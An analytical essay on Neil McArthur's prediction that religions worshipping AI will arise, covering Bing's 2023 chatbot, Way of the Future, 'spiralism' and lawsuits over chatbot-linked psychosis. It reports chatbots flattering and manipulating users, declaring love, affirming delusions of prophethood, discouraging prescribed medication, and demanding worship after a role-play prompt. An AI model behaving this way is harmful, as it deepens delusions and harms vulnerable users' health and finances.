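# Neil McArthur's 2023 essay on religions that worship AI

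## The essay and the events that prompted it

"Gods in the machine? The rise of artificial intelligence may result in new religions" is a short essay by Neil McArthur, a philosopher at the University of Manitoba in Canada. It appeared in March 2023 in The Conversation, a nonprofit website where academics write for the general public. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and programs that could hold a fluent conversation were still new to most people.

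In an essay of under a thousand words, McArthur predicts that sects that worship artificial intelligence (AI) will emerge "in the next few years, or perhaps even months". He also argues that society should welcome these sects and protect their members' rights as it protects those of older faiths. A reader could accept either claim and reject the other. McArthur warns that chatbots might urge followers to do something destructive, that sects might fight over doctrine, and that the companies behind the chatbots might exploit believers. He wants regulation to deal with exploitation and incitement, but he opposes suppressing the religions or making companies restrict their chatbots to keep such religions from forming.

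McArthur was then an associate professor and the director of his university's Centre for Professional and Applied Ethics. Some of his earlier work was about sex and technology. He and his colleague Markie Twist coined the word "digisexuality" for a sexual identity in which technology matters more to a person than human partners do. In a 2024 University of Manitoba podcast episode, *Demystifying AI with artificial intelligence expert, Neil McArthur*, he objected to stigmatising it. He said that society keeps stigmatising unfamiliar sexual identities, such as kink and asexuality, then realising that this was wrong and accepting them. He argued that people should have learned by now to "skip the stigmatization stage".

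The essay on religion applies that reasoning to a new group. McArthur argues that AI worship is coming whatever anyone thinks of it, that its followers will face stigma as those of other unconventional faiths have, and that the decent course is therefore to start with acceptance. The reasoning does not fit this group quite as well, though. McArthur had watched people mock digisexuals on YouTube and in the press, whereas in March 2023 he was defending worshippers he only expected to exist. He also said in the podcast that his general tolerance of how adults choose to live depends on their informed consent, which means knowing what the bots are and whether they manipulate their users. It is not clear that a person who takes a company's product for a god meets that condition.

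In the same interview, McArthur still expected new churches but was more cautious, saying "potentially" where he had written "inevitable" in the essay. He distinguished what was already happening, such as an app called Text with Jesus that imitates biblical characters, from his own "speculation" that AI could become the object or source of new religions.

### Bing in February 2023

The kind of chatbot that impressed McArthur runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It answers a question by making these predictions repeatedly, building the answer a piece at a time. Fortune (2023) reported that these systems had mastered grammar from a huge trove of books and online writing and could compose songs and recipes on command, but remained "error-prone and unwieldy". Because the training text includes love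 letters and science fiction about captive machines, a chatbot's replies can start to resemble either during a long conversation.

Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing on 7 February as a limited preview with a waiting list. It said the chatbot ran on a model from its partner OpenAI that was tailored to search and more powerful than OpenAI's own chatbot, ChatGPT. Microsoft suggested asking the new chatbot to plan an anniversary trip or to check whether a particular sofa would fit in a particular car.

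Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, also talked with Bing's chatbot. Fortune (2023) reported that over two hours its messages went from cordial to mistrustful and then to open declarations of love. It wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive, and it urged Roose to leave his wife. Roose had praised the new Bing a week earlier, but in a column that the NZ Herald reprinted, he called himself "deeply unsettled, even frightened" and judged that the chatbot was not ready for human contact.

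Within about ten days of the launch, Microsoft had capped users at 50 messages a day and five exchanges per conversation, and had stopped the chatbot from discussing itself, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. Some users were dismayed. One started a popular Reddit thread called "Sorry, You Don't Actually Know the Pain is Fake", arguing that Bing was sentient and far more self-aware than a dog.

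McArthur drew on all of this, and his evidence varies in strength. The Roose transcript is a solid record of what the program could produce. He also claims that believers in the chatbot's "genuine agency" dominated a Bing forum on Reddit, but he quotes a single comment, whose writer says only that Bing "seems to have its own agenda". Nobody in these episodes worshipped an AI; Roose was frightened, and the Reddit users pitied the chatbot. McArthur nonetheless presents the chatbot's declaration of love as a case of an AI soliciting followers.

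### The preprint

In a longer paper that he posted the same month, *AI Worship as a New Form of Religion*, McArthur (2023) attributes the "creepy" exchange with Roose to the romantic stories and dialogues in the model's training text. He adds that the same text is full of prophets and deities who call for followers. It is reasonable to infer that a model that can imitate a lover could also imitate a god who wants disciples. The essay leaves this argument out, so readers have to take the jump from love to worship on trust.

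The preprint also describes systems like Bing's chat mode as "apparently conscious", a concept missing from the essay. McArthur doesn't formally define the term but gives Bing as an example, since it showed "disconcerting (if illusory)" signs of an independent mind. He can set aside the question of whether machines can be conscious, because a system doesn't need to be conscious to have a huge psychological effect on its users. His prediction requires only that people respond to a program as if someone were there, and by February 2023 some clearly did. The year before, Google had fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, after he claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient.

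The term "apparent consciousness" doesn't specify to whom the consciousness must be apparent. The same output that moved one Reddit user to pity would strike another as autocomplete. Apparent consciousness therefore depends on the user as well as the software, and on how the company has set the program up that week. McArthur recognizes the company's role, citing Replika, a companion chatbot whose makers abruptly removed its ability to talk explicitly about sex in February 2023. Users who considered themselves in a relationship with it were so distressed that forum moderators posted details of suicide prevention hotlines. That October, McArthur (2023) returned to the episode in *The sexbots are coming*, calling it a "mass cold-shouldering event". In the preprint, he warns that if a company did the same to a chatbot that people worshipped, some worshippers might turn violently on its designers.

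The essay omits much else from the preprint. In the preprint, McArthur roughly estimates how many worshippers there could be, using Scientology as a benchmark, and compares the sects he expects with QAnon, the American conspiracy movement that grew up on internet message boards. He sets out the criteria that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, applies to churches, while the essay makes only a general remark about tax authorities. He describes a milder faith that reveres AI in general, much as nature spirituality reveres nature, without a particular chatbot as its god. He also warns that believers in repressive countries face a specific danger, because the company that runs a chatbot will know who prays to it, and hackers or governments could obtain that information. Finally, he recommends optimism about AI-based religions "at least until we have evidence" that they are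 more destructive and divisive than existing ones, a sentence that would have changed the essay's tone had he kept it.

The appendix is a play called "The Prophet's Revelation", written by ChatGPT. McArthur had found that the chatbot answered theological questions with a stock sentence about having no personal beliefs, so he asked it instead to write a play about a prophet with a new theology, and it did so at once. The prophet announces in a desert that the old theology is flawed, then tells a crowd in a temple that the divine is love and is present in every living thing. A skeptic asks whether these are the ramblings of a madman, and the last act ends in a garden with a hug. The play shows that a user could get round the chatbot's restrictions, but it is thin as scripture. McArthur expects chatbots to give "original and sophisticated" answers to theological questions, yet the play's theology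 would pass without comment in many existing congregations. ChatGPT in early 2023 was a weak writer compared with later models, so the appendix is weak evidence of what those models could do.

### Way of the Future

McArthur opens the essay by announcing "the birth of a new kind of religion". He does not mention in either the essay or the preprint that an American engineer had already founded a church for the worship of AI, obtained tax exemption for it and closed it down.

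The engineer was Anthony Levandowski, who worked on self-driving cars at Google and then at Uber. Hackett (2017) reported in *The Self-Driving Car Engineer Uber Fired After Google Sued Worships AI—Literally* that he registered Way of the Future in California in September 2015. According to the filing, the church would promote "the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and improve society by understanding and worshipping it. A writer for the University of Chicago Divinity School noted that "realization" could mean either discovering a Godhead that already exists or building one.

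Levandowski had in mind a god that people would build. He told Wired's reporter, Harris (2017), that he and others were raising a god and wanted to raise it well. He believed that something vastly more intelligent than people would one day take charge of the planet, and that humans should make sure it knew who had helped it along. He asked whether people would rather be its pets or its livestock. Barbour, in *Technology will never be a god*, sums up the idea as worshipping a god before its birth, since that might be the only way to escape its wrath.

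Press accounts of the church give conflicting dates. Some put its founding in 2017, because it did nothing before then. The tax documents that Harris read list no activities, assets, income or expenses for 2015 and 2016. Levandowski drew up the church's bylaws on 16 May 2017, the day after Uber threatened to fire him over a trade-secrets dispute with Google's sister company Waymo. Hackett wrote in late September 2017 that the church had not yet applied for tax exemption, but the IRS correspondence that Harris saw shows that it filed papers in May and received the exemption in August.

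Anthony Levandowski's AI church dissolved at the end of 2020, according to state and federal records first cited by TechCrunch and used in Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). The news broke in February 2021, and Epstein's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* gives that month as the closing date. The church's funds, $175,172 according to Business Insider, had barely changed since 2017. Levandowski donated them to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation.

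Worshippers are hard to find in this history. The church never had a building, and in late 2017 it had no liturgy or scripture, although Levandowski planned a gospel called the Manual. Harris contacted the people named as advisers in the church's filings. One, listed as chief financial officer, was surprised to see his name there and denied any connection with the church. Another, a friend from university, had taken it for a nerdy joke or a marketing scheme when Levandowski mentioned a "robot church", and had heard nothing about it since. After the church closed, Buck wondered in *The Way of the Future is now a thing of the past* whether it had shown the worship of AI to be a dead end.

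The omission weakens McArthur's claim of novelty less than it first seems to. Way of the Future had a founder, a stated object of worship and recognition from the tax office, so if those are enough to make a religion, the birth he announced had taken place years earlier. But there is little sign that anyone actually worshipped there, and if a religion requires worshippers, a new one could still have been the first in March 2023. That defence raises another problem, because Levandowski attracted no visible congregation despite having money, worldwide publicity and legal standing. McArthur should have given readers some reason to think that the next attempt would go differently.

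Levandowski's god was a future machine that nobody could yet consult. He told Harris that believers would one day be able to talk to God literally and know that God was listening. This is very close to the first feature McArthur gives for AI-based religions, which is daily, direct communication with the deity. By 2023 anyone could have such a conversation in a web browser with an existing program, and on this reading that access was what was new. Authority would also work differently. Levandowski's bylaws made him "Dean" until he died or resigned and let him appoint three of his four advisers, while McArthur expects sects without priests, since every member can question the god personally. McArthur mentions Levandowski's kind of god only briefly, in a passage on the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far surpasses human intelligence, and he declines to predict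 when or whether it might arrive.

The church would also have supported McArthur's second thesis. He says that tax authorities are usually broad-minded about what counts as a religion and asks them to be equally tolerant of AI-based ones. The IRS had already recognized the church, after about three months.

Eight months after the essay, Levandowski announced the return of Way of the Future on a Bloomberg programme, according to Business Insider's *Former Google engineer and Trump pardonee Anthony Levandowski relaunches his AI church* (25 November 2023). He said that "a couple thousand people" were joining him, and described AI as something that could see everything, be everywhere and perhaps guide people as a god would. Religion Watch's *On/File*, a running record of religious groups kept at Baylor University, recorded the revival with the same figure, which it took from a news website. The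 figure came from Levandowski, whose earlier list of advisers had included a man who knew nothing about it.

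## Will people come to worship AI?

### Advice, oracles, worship and invented religions

Writers on AI and religion tend to conflate at least four things. A person may ask a chatbot for spiritual advice, as they might ask a priest or open a self-help book. They may treat it as an oracle, a source whose answers carry authority even though nobody can say how it arrived at them. They may worship the AI itself as a deity or higher being. And an AI may compose a religion, with a name and a creed, whether or not anyone follows it. McArthur predicts worship, so evidence of the other three supports his prediction only if something connects it to worship.

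Headlines often describe using a chatbot for emotional support as a religious practice, though telling a chatbot about a bad week is not the same as consulting an oracle. In autumn 2026 Fortune republished two essays by academics that cite the same Pew Research Center survey, in which about one in ten American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support. The headline of Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026) has those Americans "reviving the pagan practice of prophecy", and Fortune's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming spiritual advisers for millions, data shows* (2026) calls the chatbots spiritual advisers.

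Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion, often hears the question "Will AI create a religion?" after her public talks. In *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, Singler and Eiviler (2025) show that people mean different things by the question. Some ask whether AI will make a religion as humans do. Others ask whether AI will inspire humans to make one, as natural phenomena, charismatic figures and earlier technologies have. People who think religions come from gods may be asking whether a machine could have a genuine religious experience, or whether AI will spread a false faith that distracts from the true one.

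McArthur means that AI will inspire humans. He expects chatbots to supply much of the doctrine, but people have to believe it. Singler also sorted the answers that people give online. Most were yes, and nearly all were certain. One of her categories is "Yes, and it is inevitable", and McArthur also uses the word "inevitable". She attributes the certainty to the way people offer opinions on the internet.

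Apps that let a user "text with Jesus" are mostly a source of advice. The user's god is Jesus, and the software imitates him. If the user believes that Christ is choosing the words, the app becomes an oracle, but the user's god is still Christ. The same holds for GitaGPT, whose avatars of Krishna give guidance from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI — and millions are listening* (Anis, 2026) quotes the Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda, who grants that AI may help with information and training but says it "can't actually transmit spirituality". He objects to AI as a teacher, which is a different worry from idolatry.

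The Church of Molt is a case of AI composing a religion. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks), opened at the end of January 2026 and admitted humans only as observers. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) reports that it had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days. An agent called RenBot then announced that it had taken the title "The Shellbreaker" and started a religion, Crustafarianism. People set agents up and can tell them what to write, so it is hard to tell from the posts how much of this the agents came up with. This uncertainty hardly matters for McArthur's prediction, which is about human worshippers, because the ones professing this faith were agents.

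Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) describes an earlier case that comes closer, an AI-generated religion with human devotees and its own crypto token. The token makes the evidence less clear, because someone might profess the faith hoping to sell tokens at a profit.

### The steps from awe to belief

McArthur starts from the awe and sometimes terror that chatbots inspired in their early users, emotions he considers central to religious experience. In the preprint he quotes Derek Thompson of The Atlantic, who had read a story that ChatGPT wrote using Kurt Vonnegut's rules for fiction and suggested that anyone who felt no awe was turning into a robot. But people feel awe at eclipses and cathedrals without worshipping them. Even if every religion began in awe, most awe doesn't lead to religion. Awe also fades, and people were soon using the same programs to draft emails.

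He then lists five characteristics that generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or music on request, shares with gods and prophets:

- It displays more intelligence than most humans, and its knowledge appears limitless.
- It can write poetry, compose music and make art in almost any style, almost instantly.
- It has no ordinary human concerns or needs, such as pain, hunger or sexual desire.
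- It can guide people in their daily lives.
- It is immortal.

The claims about intelligence and creativity look stronger now than in 2023, because the models have improved so much. In TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God*, Singler says users often treat chatbots as all-knowing, which brings the chatbots close to "our existing models of theistic entities".

Freedom from human needs is a weaker point. The Greek gods feasted and lusted, and people still worshipped them. McArthur cites Bing's declarations of love as evidence that an AI may solicit followers, but they also count against the idea that AI is free from human needs.

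The case for AI's immortality is weaker still. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, recounts how OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it a few days later after its users campaigned. A being that depends on such a campaign to survive is not immortal in the usual sense. A believer could reply that the god is the character and not the model. Lopez found something closer to reincarnation, with users keeping files that describe a chatbot's personality so that they could bring it back, sometimes on another company's system.

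The list also leaves out much of what people have expected of gods, such as making the world, judging the dead or sending rain, and few people expect these things of a chatbot. The five traits might well lead someone to trust or love a program without worshipping it. McArthur calls it "a short step" from believing that an AI is sentient and cleverer than most humans to believing that it deserves worship, but he doesn't say what makes people take that step.

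In *The GPT Oracle*, the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari explain the attraction differently. They argue that people grant a chatbot authority partly because neither its users nor its designers can follow how it reaches an answer. Older oracles also relied on opacity. To consult the Ram Shalaka, a Hindu oracle, a person puts a finger on a random square of a 15-by-15 grid, and a fixed counting procedure leads to a verse of scripture, which they take as the answer. The answer seems disinterested because it depends on chance, and it seems to come from beyond human limits because nobody can explain how chance connects with the question.

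This covers cases that McArthur's traits don't. A printed grid displays no intelligence and composes no music, yet people consult it. But Keane and Tewari are explaining why people consult oracles, not why they worship. The Greeks who took their questions to Delphi worshipped Apollo, and his priestess only conveyed the answers. Unlike the grid, which takes no account of who is asking, a chatbot also adapts to the person typing and often agrees with them. If an oracle gets its authority from seeming disinterested, a flattering chatbot should have less of it.

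McArthur's next premise, that chatbots will produce text that can pass for doctrine, needs little defence. In *The Automatic Faith Project*, Embry (2025) asked five chatbots to invent a religion and gave no guidelines. ChatGPT produced the Path of Luma, and harmony was a common theme across the five. The difficulty is finding a community that treats the text as binding, which is what makes it scripture. A chatbot can write creeds far faster than anyone can gather a congregation.

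He adds that an AI may ask for worship, though in 2023 he could cite only the Bing chatbot's request for love. In February 2024, after Microsoft had renamed the chatbot Copilot, users posted replies in which it called itself SupremacyAGI and demanded worship. The prompt that people were passing around already gave Copilot that name and complained that the law required the user to worship it, so the program was continuing a story that the user had begun. Microsoft called this an exploit and said it had added precautions. The episode shows how easily a user can get such text, but it is little evidence of whether a chatbot will demand worship from someone who hasn't raised the subject.

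Some readers may still be receptive. A Church Times writer quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, imagines becoming "a kind of godlike overmind". The writer expects some people to take such talk seriously because the material in Claude's training data has shaped their imaginations too.

McArthur's last premise is scale. He expects billions of users "in various states of psychological vulnerability", and he is surely right that some of them will believe. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a man named James, who thought he was communicating with "a digital god" and got a rush from every prompt. Other users come to see themselves, rather than the AI, as the holy figure. KQED describes a wave of self-proclaimed messiahs and prophets who lost touch with reality after talking to chatbots. These are scattered individuals, though, and a sect needs believers who find one another and agree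 on something, which a large number of users does not guarantee.

### The arithmetic in the preprint

In the preprint, McArthur suggests how large the new religions might become. If a billion people use chatbots and 0.05% of them come to see AI as worthy of worship, there will be 500,000 worshippers, about as many as he says Scientology has. He gives no evidence for the 0.05%, and a share of 0.001% would produce only 10,000 worshippers.

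McArthur gives no source for the Scientology figure either. The Church of Scientology has claimed millions of members, while the American Religious Identification Survey estimated about 25,000 in the United States in 2008. If the true worldwide total were, say, 50,000, one worshipper in every 20,000 chatbot users would match it. Correcting the figure would make it easier for AI worship to match Scientology in size, but it would also make McArthur's comparison less impressive.

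His other benchmark is QAnon. He cites a Public Religion Research Institute poll that classed 14% of Americans as QAnon believers, and converts this to "around 47 million people". The poll covered only adults, but 47 million is 14% of about 336 million, roughly the whole US population including children. Fourteen percent of the 258 million adults in the 2020 census is about 36 million.

The larger problem is that the 14% had only agreed with three statements, among them that Satan-worshipping paedophiles control the government and that a storm will soon sweep the elites from power. None of the statements mentioned QAnon, so a person could agree with all three without having heard of it. Members of a movement usually know that they belong to it and do something on its behalf. A pollster could similarly find millions of people who agree that AI knows more than any human and gives good advice,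 even if none of them had ever worshipped it.

### Spiralism

Spiralism is the nearest thing so far to the sects McArthur described. It is a set of mystical beliefs about "the Spiral" that recur in many users' conversations with chatbots. Lopez, an AI researcher, read Reddit and a few other sites and found almost no cases before January 2025, then a surge in early April, about two years after McArthur's essay. Most cases began with GPT-4o.

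In the pattern Lopez describes, a user reports having "awakened" an AI and posts a manifesto in its name. The two call themselves a "dyad". They then start a project, which often involves spreading "seeds", prompts that other people can paste into their own chatbots to bring up a similar character. Lopez tried a few seeds, which worked about half the time. In the final stage, the AI writes nearly everything on the user's account. This pattern is better evidence of an AI soliciting followers than anything McArthur had in 2023, although many of the users went looking for the experience.

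The number of people involved is uncertain. Lopez writes that she went through "hundreds if not thousands of possible accounts", which describes how much she read, not how many cases she confirmed. *Spiralism* (Jacobs, 2026), a Swedish news report, gives her estimate of about 10,000 accounts describing similar experiences during 2025. Even if each account were one worshipper, that would be a fiftieth of McArthur's half million. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a report in The Verge that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. Some of their owners seemed to be preaching to the training data of future models.

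Spiralism partly matches the form McArthur predicted. Each user talks directly to their own AI, and Lopez describes no priests, though the human in a dyad often receives the title "Flamebearer". As McArthur expected, believers gather online, on Reddit and Discord.

He also expected endlessly varied doctrine and sharp disputes over which AI was truly divine, but this prediction fits the evidence poorly. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* notes that people using different companies' chatbots kept encountering the same vocabulary of recursion, resonance and fractals. Some of Lopez's users were upset to find their private revelations in other people's posts and assumed someone had stolen them. Copied prompts explain some of the similarity. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, though she can't say whether they amount to a shared ideology. The AI characters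 did write their own protocols and doctrines, but they were generally cooperative about one another's.

Probably none of this is worship. The dyads often describe themselves as lovers, friends or brothers, and many campaign for an AI bill of rights, which people don't usually do for a god. A commenter on Lopez's post suggested that the users might see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to sentient beings in trouble. The psychiatrist Joe Pierre, whom Jacobs quotes, doubts that spiralism is a real religion or sect. He regards it as a modern form of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a computer with human qualities when it communicates like a human. Robotheism, a small online movement whose promoters call AI God, is closer to what McArthur meant, but reliable numbers for it are hard to find.

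### Religious talk on Reddit

In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) use the word "GPTheology" for the perception of AI as divine and describe its believers as a rising "sect". They searched six Reddit forums, five about technology, the future or philosophy and one about Christianity, for phrases such as "AI god", "worship AI" and "pray to AI". For each of four themes, they took the 30 top-ranked posts from the relevant forums and up to ten comments on each post, which gave them 2,051 texts. A language model extracted 7,857 statements with a religious or spiritual meaning, and an algorithm merged similar ones into 29 groups. The researchers then compared these groups with elements of traditional religion such as prophets, miracles and rituals.

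This method can't show how common such beliefs are, because Cheres and colleagues searched for phrases such as "worship AI" and did not count the posts that lacked them. Top-ranked posts are also popular ones, which may not be typical. Some of the phrases have no religious content, such as "I talk to ChatGPT every day", which was filed under prayer and ritual. Cheres and colleagues also take the users' religious language as confirmation that they had not imposed the idea of GPTheology from outside, although they had searched for that language.

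The texts are also mixed. One user jokes about staying polite so that the AI revolution will spare them. Some Christians warn that AI could produce the Antichrist, which is close to the opposite of worship. Singler and Eiviler describe similar variety in a small number of posts about being "blessed by the algorithm". Some came from drivers pleased with their gig work, and others were parody. The Reddit study is more useful as a catalogue of religious ideas that people attach to AI, such as uploading the mind as a form of resurrection.

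### A guru for each user

McArthur looks for a movement, as do Cheres and colleagues, but Morgan Shipley, a scholar of religion at Michigan State University, suggests in *The Guru in Your Pocket* (2026) that there may not be one. Shipley concedes that AI has no collective creed, congregation or membership, but denies that a religion must have them. Shipley relies on the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charismatic authority, which comes from followers' belief that a leader has exceptional qualities. A chatbot answers at once, remembers what the user said before, and will tell a person what their suffering means although no correct answer exists. Over time, the user may see it as uniquely perceptive. AI wins followers "one person at a time", whereas a human leader's followers recognise that leader's authority together.

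This explains some of what Lopez saw, including accounts that preached to almost nobody. It also stretches Weber's idea. Followers who recognise a leader together can hold one another to the faith and carry it on after the leader dies, but a person alone with a chatbot has no such group. Shipley's figures are also modest. They come from the same Pew survey on emotional support, in which the share rises to one in five among adults under 30, and many of those people may see the chatbot only as a patient listener.

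If Shipley is right, McArthur could be correct about people's devotion to AI but wrong about sects forming around it. Many people might come to rely on an AI as others rely on a guru, without meeting a fellow believer or naming what they do.

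## Should AI worship be welcomed and protected?

McArthur acknowledges that AI worship has risks. In his essay for The Conversation, he says that a chatbot might tell its followers to do something destructive, or that they might read an innocent remark as such a command. He also thinks quarrels between sects could grow into public disorder. In the preprint, he describes how the designers might exploit believers. Believers could hand over personal data without hesitation, buy whatever the designers sell, lobby and vote as the designers prefer, and run intimidation campaigns against the designers' critics.

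A corrupt preacher could ask for most of this too. But the company would also have a record of every believer's private prayers, which it could use to work out which appeals would persuade each person. Sectarian conflict looks like a smaller worry so far. The spiralists, who come closest to being a sect, were mostly polite about one another's revelations.

### The case for welcome

Despite these dangers, McArthur wants society to "celebrate the arrival of AI worship", partly because it could give people meaning at a time when older faiths are losing members and seem out of touch with modern life. He also expects it to inspire art, friendships and new communities.

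Institutional religion is declining in much of the West, though Islam is growing worldwide, and a person who leaves a church may not want another one. TechRadar links the spiritual use of chatbots to this decline, loneliness and distrust of traditional authorities. If people turn to AI worship because they are lonely, it will help them only if it brings them into contact with other people. A congregation does this because its members have to meet in the same place, whereas a chatbot can be used alone at any hour.

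McArthur also argues that most AI worshippers will be peaceful, because most religious believers are. He is probably right, but established faiths have had centuries to develop ways of restraining their members. Someone who thinks God has told him to do something terrible can ask a rabbi or an imam, who will usually talk him out of it. The sects McArthur describes have no clergy, so a believer might well ask the same chatbot that produced the instruction.

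The analogy is weakest on ownership. Churches also change their teaching, sometimes by decree, and some religious leaders have grown rich on their followers' money. But their followers can still read the old texts, accuse the leader of abandoning their teaching and break away, as the Protestants did. Someone who worships a chatbot on a company's servers can't keep the old version once the company withdraws it, and may not notice a smaller change. A model that believers could download and run themselves would be safer in this respect. Elias Kruger, a Christian writer on technology, fears in AI and Faith's *Consulting an Oracle* that companion chatbots will replace human relationships while extracting profit and information from their customers.

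McArthur makes the argument about suppression only in the preprint. He says that stigma drives believers underground and amplifies extreme voices, and that religious violence "is very often the result of attempts at suppression". He gives no examples. The 1993 siege of the Branch Davidians at Waco, Texas, which ended with more than 70 deaths, would have supported his claim, but Aum Shinrikyo would not, because the Japanese sect was officially recognized as a religious corporation when its members released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. McArthur is more convincing when he says that outsiders who stay on good terms with a sect can notice it becoming extreme. Even that assumes believers form a sect that outsiders can talk to, rather than worshipping separately on their phones.

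Finally, McArthur points out that liberal democracies don't rank religions by their origins or beliefs. The authorities act against calls for violence or sedition and otherwise leave a religion alone. This is a good argument for protecting AI worshippers from discrimination but a poor one for celebrating them, because a government that is neutral between faiths can't single one out for praise.

### Chatbots and religious delusions

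McArthur's list of dangers omits the risk of a chatbot agreeing with its user. In most of the cases that doctors, journalists and lawyers described in 2025 and 2026, such agreement caused more of the trouble than orders from the chatbot did.

The best-documented case is in Shah and Morrin (2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department after sleeping about five hours in six nights. He had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then talked at length with ChatGPT about what he took for a spiritual awakening. In the transcript, which he later gave to the psychiatrists, ChatGPT told him that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". Even once he was in hospital, it suggested that others could mistake his awakening for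 mania and discouraged him from taking his prescribed antipsychotic. It also gave some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

Doctors detained the man under mental health law, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of his illness and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. In a statement for the report, the patient wrote that the same prompt in a different language model produced a suggestion that he speak to a doctor or other health professional.

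Other cases rest largely on allegations in lawsuits against OpenAI. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) describes the case closest to AI worship. Michael Lines says he came to believe that he was Jesus, then that ChatGPT was God, and finally that he should kill himself to "come home". He survived. Darian DeCruise, a student in Georgia, alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him he was a prophet, according to OECD's *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026). Hannah Madden, an account manager, began asking ChatGPT about spirituality in 2025. She alleges that it posed as divine beings and urged her to leave her job, and that she fell deep into debt, according to Creative Collaboration's *Lawsuits allege ChatGPT led to suicide, psychosis* (2025).

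In one case, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother and himself in August 2025. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that he had posted videos in which ChatGPT told him he had been chosen for a divine purpose. His mother's estate alleges that ChatGPT also told him she was spying on him. The publicly available conversations don't mention killing anyone. McArthur fears that a follower will find a call to violence in a chatbot's words. This case is close to that, but in those conversations Soelberg, not the chatbot, had divine powers.

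Psychiatrists don't yet know how much chatbots contribute to delusions. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design?*, reviewed about 15 cases, many from news reports, and found three recurring patterns: messianic revelations, belief in a sentient or godlike AI, and romantic attachment to one. They think the evidence so far shows chatbots reinforcing delusions rather than producing schizophrenia in healthy people. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, note that people with psychosis have built new technologies into their delusions for over a century. Unlike websites and satellites, a chatbot answers the user, copies their language, produces endless personal material and rarely disagrees. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that it may therefore help build the delusion.

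McArthur could reply that outsiders have often called the founders of religions mad. Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion, gives him some support in *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*. She asks whether the public would have been so concerned if these users' fantasies had not been spiritual, and points out that people have always improvised religion out of new technology. But doctors don't need to judge anyone's theology to see that a man who has hardly slept for a week and can't stop talking is ill. Society could treat such people and still leave healthy worshippers alone.

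OpenAI's figures on its users do not measure how many people worship AI. The company's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these shares came to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The smaller number is coincidentally close to the half million worshippers in McArthur's preprint.

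Neither figure measures worship. The first would include a man who thinks aircraft are stealing his thoughts, one of OpenAI's examples, but not a woman who prays calmly to a chatbot before work. The second would include people who regard the chatbot as a friend or a lover. The counts are also rough, because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, that would add 400,000 people.

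### Restricting the chatbots

In the essay, McArthur opposes making companies restrict their chatbots to prevent AI-based religions. In the preprint, he wants society to be "very aggressive" in getting companies to restrict "openly-dangerous doctrines". These positions are consistent in principle, because a company could stop its chatbot from calling for a massacre and still let it discuss the soul. The law similarly punishes incitement without banning the inciter's religion.

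The harmful messages in the cases above are harder to classify. Telling someone that he has reached the first level of enlightenment is not openly dangerous, and in another setting it would be harmless flattery. OpenAI tells its models not to affirm "ungrounded beliefs" that may be connected with mental or emotional distress. A chatbot that follows this rule won't assure an agitated user that he is a prophet, so it will probably inspire fewer religions. McArthur's essay seems to permit the rule, because the rule is meant to protect health. The preprint objects only to disabling "altogether" the functions that might lead to a religion, so it would also allow a partial restriction.

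McArthur's position is coherent, but it leaves the difficult decisions to the companies. They have to judge which beliefs are ungrounded and which users are distressed, and even specialists disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular replies were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. McArthur also argues that strict rules would fail because users bypass safeguards and companies can move abroad. If he is right, his own rule against dangerous doctrines would also be hard to enforce.

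Making a chatbot safer is also difficult because its owner has to change it, and McArthur himself had warned that believers might react to such changes with anguish or even violence. He had in mind Replika's abrupt change in February 2023.

The warning got a larger test in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind many of the cases above. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that the new model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Some users wanted the old personality back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, and Collins and colleagues report that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to return some of that personality in later updates. The company had retired GPT-4o again by February 2026, when Farivar (2026) reported DeCruise's case in *Lawsuit*.

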